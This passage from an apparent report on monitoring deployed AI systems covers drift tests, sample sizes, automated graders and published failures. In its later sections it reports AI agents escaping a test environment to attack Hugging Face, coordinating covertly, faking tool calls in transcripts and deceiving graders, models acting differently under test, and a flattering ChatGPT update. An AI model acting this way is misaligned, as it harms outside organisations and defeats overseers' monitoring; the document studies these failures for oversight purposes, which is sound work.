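| The rate of correct answers | A recession makes income a poorer guide to repayment | Compare scores with repayments | Yes |

A change in the applications, the model or the software appears as a difference between two sets of records that the bank already has or can produce. Accuracy also depends on something outside those records:

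accuracy = Σ_x P(x) · Σ_y P(y | x) · c(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of requests of type x, P(y | x) is how often the system gives reply y to such a request, and c(x, y) is 1 if the reply is right and 0 if it is wrong. The bank can estimate P(x) and P(y | x) from its logged requests and replies, but no log contains c(x, y). Accuracy could therefore fall in a recession while the logs look the same as before.

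The bank can spot some mistakes without knowing the correct answers, such as a net income higher than the gross income. It can also estimate the effect of a new mix of applicants if it assumes that accuracy within each group is unchanged. Suppose the assistant is right about 95% of employees and 75% of self-employed people. If the self-employed share rises from 25% to 40%, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, even though the system is the same. The bank still needs repayment data to check the assumption.

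Changes to a model can be hard to tell apart from changes to the surrounding software. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, examined the command-line programs that many developers use to reach models. By default, the program for Claude added 17,766 characters of instructions and descriptions of 30 tools to each question. Replies obtained through such programs differed from replies to questions sent directly. The share that a computer could read as a valid answer differed by 41 percentage points for one model but only 0.2 for another.

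The two sets of replies also came from different dates. Huang could separate the effect of time from that of the software for only one model, and for that model, time accounted for most of the apparent effect of the software. A bank that tests both the model and the whole assistant should therefore run both tests on the same day.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

The best-known claim that a deployed model had got worse came from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced. In the first version of the paper, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

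Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the test could not support this conclusion. They gave the same models 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. Whether or not a number was prime, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always called it prime and the June version nearly always called it composite. Because the original test used only primes, this change in the default answer looked like a loss of ability.

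Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the fall in accuracy was smaller, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version labelled almost 99% of the numbers composite, which gives a score of about 50% on such a test even if the model does no mathematics. The March version did better than guessing, probably because many of the new composites had obvious factors such as 2 or 5, which Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded.

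The model's behaviour had still changed substantially. Although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. The June version also added text around the code it wrote, so fewer of its replies would run without editing. Software that relied on the old format could have failed even if the code was just as good. Narayanan and Kapoor attributed the change to developers' regular fine-tuning of their models, which can suppress an ability without removing it.

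The bank could easily make the same mistake by testing only on applicants who deserved a loan, since a new version that approved everyone would score 100%. The test files need to include clear approvals, clear refusals and difficult cases, and the bank should report results for each group separately.

### Comparing two sets of replies

A model's replies vary even when the model hasn't changed, so a two-sample test can be used to check whether two sets of replies differ by more than chance would explain. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this method to test whether companies hosting Meta's open Llama models were serving the weights Meta had published.

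They gave both the hosted model and the published weights the same prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue, and collected an average of ten replies per prompt from each. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which the two texts matched. They then calculated a distance:

distance = average match within sample A + average match within sample B − 2 × average match between A and B

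For example, the published weights might answer a prompt with "income is stable" and "income is regular", and the hosted model might answer it with "income looks stable" and "income looks low". Within each sample, the two replies match in two of three words. Between the samples, the four possible pairs match in 2, 1, 1 and 1 words, an average of 1.25. The distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5.

To judge whether 1.5 is large, the tester can pool all the replies, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the distance. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the original. If the two sources behave identically, a p-value below 5% will occur at most 5% of the time. Four replies can be split into pairs in only three ways, so the p-value in this example can never fall below a third, and a real test needs many more replies.

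In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one model served by one company. They counted an endpoint as different only if its replies differed from those of the published weights at both full and half numerical precision. Eleven were different by this standard, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some replies differed from the published model's as much as a different model's would. The companies may have changed their services since.

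Replies can differ without being worse. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two services' replies explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Sometimes both services gave mostly wrong answers that were wrong in different ways.

The bank can use the same method to check whether a service has changed over time. It would store replies to fixed prompts when it first accepts the assistant, then collect new replies to the same prompts later. Replies to live applications would not work, because any difference might come from a change in the applicants.

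Everything else about the test has to stay fixed too. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked chatbots for the same ratings over 25 days. For every model, ratings differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The paper attributes this mainly to changing the order of the questions each day, since one more day of news could hardly change a judgment about events months or years old.

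### Monitoring commercial services

A two-sample test with long replies is too expensive to repeat every hour on many services. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper method for interfaces that return token log probabilities. The researchers sent the letter "x" and requested one token in reply. If the probability of a token moves from 55% to 54%, someone who sees only the chosen tokens would need tens of thousands of replies to notice. Someone who sees the probabilities can detect the shift after a few requests by averaging out the small fluctuations from batching.

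In tests on open models, this method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. The team checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in models with published weights, and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

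Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned token probabilities. For the rest, they developed a method that needs only the reply, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They searched for prompts for which the two most likely tokens are almost equally probable. At a temperature of zero, rounding differences make the model return sometimes one token and sometimes the other, but even a slight change in the weights can widen the gap enough that only one appears.

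If a reply is equally likely to be either of two tokens, three replies to the same prompt will all agree a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, all five sets will agree in only one of every 1,024 checks on average. An hourly monitor performs 8,760 checks a year, so it could still raise eight or nine false alarms a year. The team therefore counted a change only if the replies had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for just as long. Among 53 endpoints monitored for 23 days, eight changed in this way, and one of those changes matched a public changelog. At the average price of these services, hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year.

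Another way to address repeated false alarms is to report a change only when evidence accumulated over time passes a threshold. The system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) does this with 800 very short replies collected every few hours. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, a new version, new serving software and a switch to 8-bit weights at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In a November 2025 comparison of companies serving the same Kimi K2 model, the developer's own service was completely stable, while nearly every check of another company's service raised an alarm.

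These methods can detect a change but not identify its cause, because new weights, a different chip and new serving software can all produce the same signal. Chauvin and colleagues treat their log-probability method as a first alarm that should prompt closer investigation.

A test that detects no change is weaker evidence than one that detects a change. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three tests could reliably distinguish two open models from versions of them compressed to 8-bit numbers. Benchmark scores are even weaker evidence. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a compressed model can score about as well as the original, and that an auditor who doesn't know the temperature can't be sure what caused a small drop.

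A reseller may also serve a different model from the one it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. An audit of three resellers found widespread inconsistencies with the official services, and some endpoints appeared to be serving a different model. A vendor that buys access through a reseller should therefore test the reseller's service against the official one.

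### How many graded answers a test needs

Once the bank has right answers to compare with, the number it needs depends mainly on how small a fall it wants to detect. Two conventions set the standard of proof. The test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time if accuracy has not changed (the 5% level), and should detect a real change of the chosen size 80% of the time (80% power). To meet both, the change has to be at least 2.8 standard errors, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The standard error measures how much the result would vary by chance. For two separate samples of equal size, this gives

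n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of graded answers in each period, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

For a fall from 90% to 87%, the term in brackets is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.87 × 0.13 = 0.2031. Dividing by 0.03² gives about 226, and multiplying by 2.8² gives about 1,770.

| Change to detect | Graded answers needed in each period |
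|---|---|
| Accuracy falls from 90% to 80% | About 200 |
| Accuracy falls from 90% to 87% | About 1,770 |
| Accuracy falls from 90% to 89% | About 14,700 |
| A failure doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000 uses | About 2.35 million |

The bank could grade 1,770 payslip readings without much trouble, but a drop in accuracy that affects only one group is harder to detect. If 10% of applicants are self-employed, a random sample would need about 17,700 applications to include 1,770 of them. Deliberately sampling more self-employed applicants would require less grading.

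Testing both versions on the same files also reduces the number of files needed, because differences in difficulty between files cancel out. Suppose the new version gets 4% of the files wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 1% that the old one got wrong. Accuracy again falls by three percentage points, but about 430 files are enough to detect it. This method works for questions with a known answer, such as the income on a payslip, but it can't establish whether the same score still predicts repayment in a recession.

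Changes in the rate of rare failures are practically impossible to detect statistically. A bank with 100,000 applications a year would need more than 23 years of data from before the model changed and another 23 from after, and would still be comparing only about 24 failures with 47. Many serious incidents may be this rare, so a bank or vendor has to investigate individual cases and complaints instead of waiting for a statistical trend.

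A report that a test found no change should include how large a change the test could have missed. If a failure never occurred in 300,000 uses, the bank could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. With 3,000 uses and no failures, it could say only that the rate was below 1 in 1,000.

### Automated graders and their own drift

Grading thousands of live replies by hand is slow, so companies often have another language model do it. The grader's mistakes then become part of the measurement. If a grader passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, it will report

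measured accuracy = 0.95 · p + 0.20 · (1 − p)

where p is the true accuracy. A true fall from 90% to 87% appears as a fall from 87.5% to 85.25%. Because the measured fall is smaller, the bank would need about 3,640 graded answers in each period instead of 1,770.

Kaplan argues that an imperfect grader can detect change, because biases that stay constant largely cancel when it grades both versions. The exception is a change made up entirely of differences the grader cannot detect. In Kaplan's tests on two small open models, the grader accounted for only 2–16% of the random variation in a comparison. The models' randomness caused most of the rest, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better grader would have.

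When failures are rare, even a good grader creates a lot of work. If it wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies and a real failure occurs once in 100,000 replies, staff would have to read about 1,000 false alarms for each real failure.

The grader can also change. If the grader in the example began to pass only 92% of right answers, measured accuracy would fall by 2.7 points even though the credit assistant was as good as before. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an apparent case of this. An experiment used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to evaluate other AI agents and measured how strongly its judgments shaped their preferences. The effect was strong in eight runs in May 2026 but exactly zero in all eight identical runs in June.

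The paper concludes that OpenAI must have changed the model without saying so. That is possible, but an exact zero in every run could also come from a fault in the software that read the grader's replies.

As a simple safeguard, the bank could keep several hundred old replies and have the grader mark them again at each check. If the marks change, the grader has changed. The bank could also use a downloaded model as the grader and keep its weights and serving software fixed.

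Even a stable grader may measure the wrong thing. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four software maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. They would have rejected many changes that passed the benchmark's automated tests. A grader for the credit assistant might likewise reward a clear summary that left out a fact the loan officer needed. Regular human checks of a small random sample would help reveal this.

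### Models that behave differently when tested

All of these tests are reliable only if the model treats test questions like real ones. Kaplan cites research showing that models can often recognise a test, and an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised one. In Kaplan's own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests revealed at least as much drift as the others, but Kaplan could not rule out that recognising a test affected the model's answers.

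Test settings also affect whether a change is detected. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful, and then asked whether it would seek more resources or influence than its task required. With written reasoning on, the model gave acceptable answers about as often as a version trained only on good advice, but with reasoning off, it did so 30 percentage points less often. A vendor that tests with long reasoning and later shortens it to save money could therefore expose a change that its tests had missed.

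A provider could also cheat by recognising monitoring requests and sending them to the old model. A request containing only the letter "x" would be easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider caught cheating would suffer more than one that only failed to announce an update.

To make its tests harder to recognise, the bank could use old applications with the identifying details changed, and send them at irregular times through the same account and software as live ones. It could also rerun a few real applications in its usual test format. If their scores consistently differed from the original ones, the test results would be a poor guide to live behaviour.

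### Monitoring plans and substantial modifications

Article 72 leaves the choice of tests to the vendor, and the following schedule would be a reasonable way to combine them.

| When | Test | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour or day | A few short prompts sent directly to the model | Ask the provider what changed, and run the fixed files |
| Every week and after each known update | Several hundred fixed files run through the whole assistant | Have staff inspect every file with a new outcome |
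| Every month | Comparison of the types of application received | Add new types to the test files |
| Every quarter | Human-checked grading of recent live replies, with enough from each important group | Estimate the fall in accuracy and look for its cause |
| When repayment data arrive | Comparison of scores with repayments | Reconsider the scoring rule |

For the fixed files, *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests for which the old and new versions produce different outcomes. It also recommends testing each update on a fresh set of requests, since fixed files gradually become unrepresentative. The measure does not show whether the new outcomes are better, and it misses changes in wording that leave the outcome the same.

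The bank first needs to know how often outcomes change between runs of the same version. If two such runs differ on 8 of 500 files, and the next version differs from the old one on 31, the update probably changed some outcomes. The rate of change without an update varies by model. In Huang's tests, Claude models gave the same answer to identical questions 97.5–98.8% of the time after two to four weeks, while a GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time after a few days.

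The vendor should also decide in advance what size of change requires action. A team that chooses the threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find a reason to do nothing. A weekly test at the 5% level will raise two or three false alarms a year, so the plan should require a second test before anyone withdraws the product.

None of these alarms alone establishes a "substantial modification", because the vendor may have planned for the change, or the change may affect neither compliance nor the intended purpose. The short prompts can show that the model probably changed and roughly when. The vendor's documents show whether it had planned for the change, and the fixed files and graded replies provide evidence of whether the assistant still complies. Measure 7.6 of the Code of Practice may require the model provider to report an update to the AI Office, but only if the update matters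 for systemic risk.

Accuracy can also fall without any modification, as in a recession, but the vendor must still check whether the assistant remains accurate enough to comply. Conversely, a new model version may keep the same overall accuracy but reject more self-employed applicants and approve more employees. A single accuracy figure would not reveal this change, which could be the one that matters most under the Act.

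## What records showed in reported failures

Users noticed some of the worst faults in recent AI products before the companies' own tests detected them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have published accounts of several such failures since 2025. They have also described more serious failures, in which AI agents attacked other organisations' systems during internal tests. In most of these cases the companies had plenty of records but struggled to connect or interpret them.

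### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it far too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

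The reasons the tests had missed the problem were fairly easy to establish afterwards. None of the release evaluations measured flattery. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of rating as a training signal, so the updated model would probably score well on that part of the trial.

The cause was harder to identify. OpenAI knew which changes it had combined in the update, and each had looked beneficial on its own. It initially thought that together they may have weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. A good lineage record narrowed the possible causes to a short list, but it did not show how much each change contributed. OpenAI could have tested this by retraining the model with one change left out at a time, but it does not report doing so.

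Customers had much less information. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all under the same name, and it admits it did not proactively announce this one. A company that had saved all its employees' chats could have seen the tone change in late April, but probably could not have told from them that OpenAI had replaced the model.

### Three faults in serving Claude

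In August and September 2025, some Claude models gave worse answers even though Anthropic had not changed their weights. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the software that served them. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial condensed copy of Anthropic's postmortem, gives more figures.

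| Fault | Period in 2025 | Known extent |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Unlikely tokens appeared in replies, such as Thai characters in English text | 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 |
| The software sometimes discarded the most likely token | Late August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

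Users complained before Anthropic had isolated the faults. In its public status record, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked them for detailed reports that helped it do so. The routing fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic corrected it.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the postmortem, as quoted in *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025). If a stray token appears halfway through a calculation but the model still reaches the right answer, a benchmark counts the answer as correct, even though a user would see the stray token.

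Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the search further. They limit when engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not freely examine the bad replies for a pattern. Anthropic also had no ready way to match complaints with recent server changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to a routine change that day in how the company spread requests across servers, which had made the misrouting worse.

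The share of requests affected was a poor guide to the number of people affected. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of messages had gone astray independently, a user would have reached a 30% chance of this after about 45 messages:

1 − (1 − 0.008)^45 ≈ 0.30

The rate actually rose, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the problem was concentrated among particular users. A bank in this position would need to know which applications were affected, and an overall percentage would not identify them.

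With the third fault, the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and the fault could behave differently when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, so it remained uncertain whether the fault had affected that model's replies. The company reversed the change there as a precaution.

The bank's log would have shown the same model version before, during and after the failure. The field in the sample log entry that might have distinguished good replies from bad ones records the model provider's hardware and serving software, which the bank does not know. Regular test prompts would not have helped much at first. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, an hourly prompt would have reached a wrong server about once in five days, and a single odd reply would have looked like random variation.

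### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026, this time in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning before each answer, to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April because users preferred better answers.
- On 26 March, it introduced a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
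- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short, which made the model's code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

In this case too, users noticed the decline first. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the faults.

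The bug in the idle sessions had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of test. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments complicated the search. One of them hid the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version.

The short-reply instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing before Anthropic found the problem with it by experiment. The company removed individual lines from the standing instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic could do this because it had the exact text of the instructions and could still run both models. The vendor of the credit assistant would need to keep every version of its own instructions to do the same.

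The change to the reasoning setting would have been easy to find in a request log, because Claude Code sends that setting with each request. Anthropic had also explained the new default in a notice to users. Anthropic learned only from users' complaints that they would rather wait longer for a better answer, which the log could not have shown.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents left an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into systems at the model-hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the test. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July in its technical report. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI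 sells, also took part.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

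Hugging Face recognised the intrusion first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the incident on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. By then, OpenAI had received several warnings about its agents.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message channel, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes no wider response |
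| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network | Staff traced it to an evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an overloaded server, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff took the server offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Staff stopped the evaluation and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

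OpenAI therefore discovered its role in the break-in nine days after the agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems, and 55 days after its own team had seen the warning signs in May. It made the discovery while investigating an alert on 19 July about attacks on its own systems, which played no part in the break-in.

More logging would probably not have shortened this delay much. Staff had seen the message channel in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance in early July. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It disclosed the incident on 21 July, a day after making the connection, so a reporting deadline that runs from awareness would not have shortened the longer delay.

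The two companies connected their records through details that happened to appear in both. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used. The companies used these details in place of the common identifier that Mahale would require in every company's log. The agents would have been much harder to identify if they had left fewer traces in both sets of records.

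Hugging Face's records also provided evidence that OpenAI did not control. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach adds up the daily totals in Hugging Face's report and gets 17,613 recovered actions, beginning on 9 July.

### What investigators could learn from the transcripts

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. It worked from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their written reasoning, and from a copy of the main message channel. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

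In their written reasoning, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task and gave reasons for joining in anyway. OpenAI likewise found that its models wrote openly about trying to deceive the software that graded them. This reasoning was among the best evidence the investigators had, although experiments show that written reasoning can omit what influenced an answer.

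The transcripts did not settle the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the test. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers. Both accounts rest on transcripts from a very large number of agents, and those agents may well have had different aims.

In more than 7% of the transcripts, METR found at least one tool call that an agent had deliberately faked, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. Every case it found was a small test of the technique and easy to spot. METR saw no sign that an agent had successfully rewritten a transcript afterwards, but could not rule this out.

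OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different copies of the record. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing and did not check its claims. METR's finding still supports keeping logs out of an agent's reach, as Kainan and Hershman propose.

Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because its environment had restarted. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the action times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

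To find out how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random from the channel and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the channel. This check was possible because the channel's contents were stored separately from the transcripts. Agents could have altered those contents before OpenAI copied them on 20 July, because they already had administrator access to the system that held them, but METR thought it unlikely that they had done so materially.

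Nobody could rerun the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and locked away its weights. OpenAI said that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented the most direct test of a cause, which is to rerun an agent under changed conditions. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, interview employees and search the training data. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests retraining models without parts of their data.

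METR had far too much material for people to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, for much of the analysis. The work used roughly $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free. The model overlooked a large amount of data in an early chart and separately reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR corrected these errors but expects that others remain, and it could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it.

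OpenAI also searched its training records. It found that cheating, and probing of systems outside the task, had become more common during the training runs that led to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. Impossible tasks also seem to have contributed. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel. These findings make a convincing explanation, but OpenAI does not report testing it by training a model without the suspect tasks.

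OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company expanded this monitoring after studying the incident. The claim therefore doesn't show how well the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar kind of failure, which matters more for preventing the next incident.

### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

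After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked whether something similar had happened in its own tests. According to Fortune (2026), it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents in which a model had reached the open internet. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts brought the total to four (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

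In the tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and an internal research model attacked other outside systems. The same outside partner had built all of these evaluations.

Anthropic does not seem to have noticed these incidents as they happened. One from January 2026 came to light only in August. The transcripts existed, but nobody had a reason to search them until another company reported a similar problem. A reviewer could also have misread them, since the instructions in the transcript said that the targets were simulated. To see that the targets were real, the reviewer would have needed to check the network settings or the addresses that the model contacted.

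In its own assessment, Anthropic concluded that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was repeatedly willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A log of tool calls alone would have shown the attacks, but Anthropic needed Claude's written reasoning to judge that it had misread the evidence.

Anthropic also ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports finding no case in which a model had broken out of its own test software to reach outside systems. Models had used several configuration errors but compromised nothing outside the test environment. These findings cover only tests that used this software and behaviour that the monitors could recognise.

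METR has agreed to investigate these incidents too, initially for eight weeks. Its work at OpenAI covered less than three weeks of activity, but this time it also has access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. It should therefore be better able to judge whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

It is debatable how far the AI Act applies to failures in internal tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which seems to cover OpenAI's research model. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials, and these tests reached real systems by accident. The exclusion looks weaker for models that OpenAI also sells, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

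### Failures that nobody reports

A failure becomes a published case only if someone notices it and the company decides to describe it:

published cases = failures × share noticed × share of those published

Suppose companies had 20 conspicuous failures and 200 subtle ones, noticed 90% of the conspicuous failures and 2% of the subtle ones, and published half of what they noticed. The public would read about nine conspicuous failures and two subtle ones, although the subtle ones were ten times as common.

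The delays in published cases are misleading for the same reason.

| Failure | Who noticed first | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | Some testers before release, then users | 3 days from the start of the release until the problem was clear |
| Misrouted Claude requests | Users | 30 days until the fix |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | Users | 15 days until the fix |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 9 days until OpenAI made the connection |
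| Anthropic's January incident | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts | About 7 months until discovery |

Such a table leaves out failures that nobody has discovered, so the typical delay appears shorter than it is. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic's list contained three incidents but not the January one, which had happened about six months earlier.

Users were the most useful source of warnings about the faults in ChatGPT and Claude because they could see that something was wrong, which a loan applicant usually can't. If the credit assistant began to give self-employed people slightly lower scores, each would receive an ordinary refusal letter with no sign of a fault.

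Companies that store only flagged conversations have a similar gap in their records, and it widens when a filter is off, as in the chats described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

These cases also come from two model developers that chose to publish them, and none involves a bank, an employer or a vendor of high-risk systems. They can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur or to rank companies by safety. A developer that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes the results will appear to have more incidents than one that doesn't search its transcripts.

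## What is recorded in practice, and the limits set by privacy law and contracts

Outsiders know little about what AI companies record, because the main surveys measure only what companies publish. A company may keep detailed logs without disclosing them, or publish a good monitoring policy but store very little. Companies also have reasons to keep less than an investigator would want. Data-protection law limits how long they may hold personal data, some customers insist that the model provider store nothing, and a large collection of logs is a target for thieves and litigants.

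### What model developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no items. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the index team compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average score was about 41, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14.

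| Topic | Average share of items disclosed |
|---|---|
| How the company acquired its training data | 31% |
| Size, languages and content of the training data | 15% |
| Use of the model, including the policy on keeping and deleting data | 25% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |

The monitoring items cover, for example, whether a company publishes a protocol for reporting misuse or a summary of user feedback. None covers whether the company stores prompts or could find a particular one, so a score of 43% doesn't measure how completely companies keep logs.

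A company can score well on the index even when it lacks records, because it generally earns the point if it states what information it lacks and names the party it depends on for it. Writer, which sells mainly to businesses, received full marks for usage data, although it disclosed that it lacks key information from its customers about how they use its models. Such a disclosure helps a regulator who needs to know whom to ask, but it does not replace a log.

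The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the two averages are hard to compare because 55 of the 100 items were new, only nine were unchanged, and the index's team had deliberately made several stricter. Wan and colleagues interpret the fall as a decline in transparency, and some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing its training compute. The index also can't measure the documentation that Annex XI requires, because providers give it to authorities and not to the public.

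The results on model versions matter most to the vendor of the credit assistant. All 13 companies published a change log, but six disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Seven disclosed which models their own model was derived from.

The non-profit Partnership on AI also follows 13 providers. It reviewed more than 150 documents to see how well providers share information on topics including usage, incidents and policy violations, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that providers increasingly share such information privately. If providers told regulators more and the public less, a public index would show a decline even though oversight might have improved.

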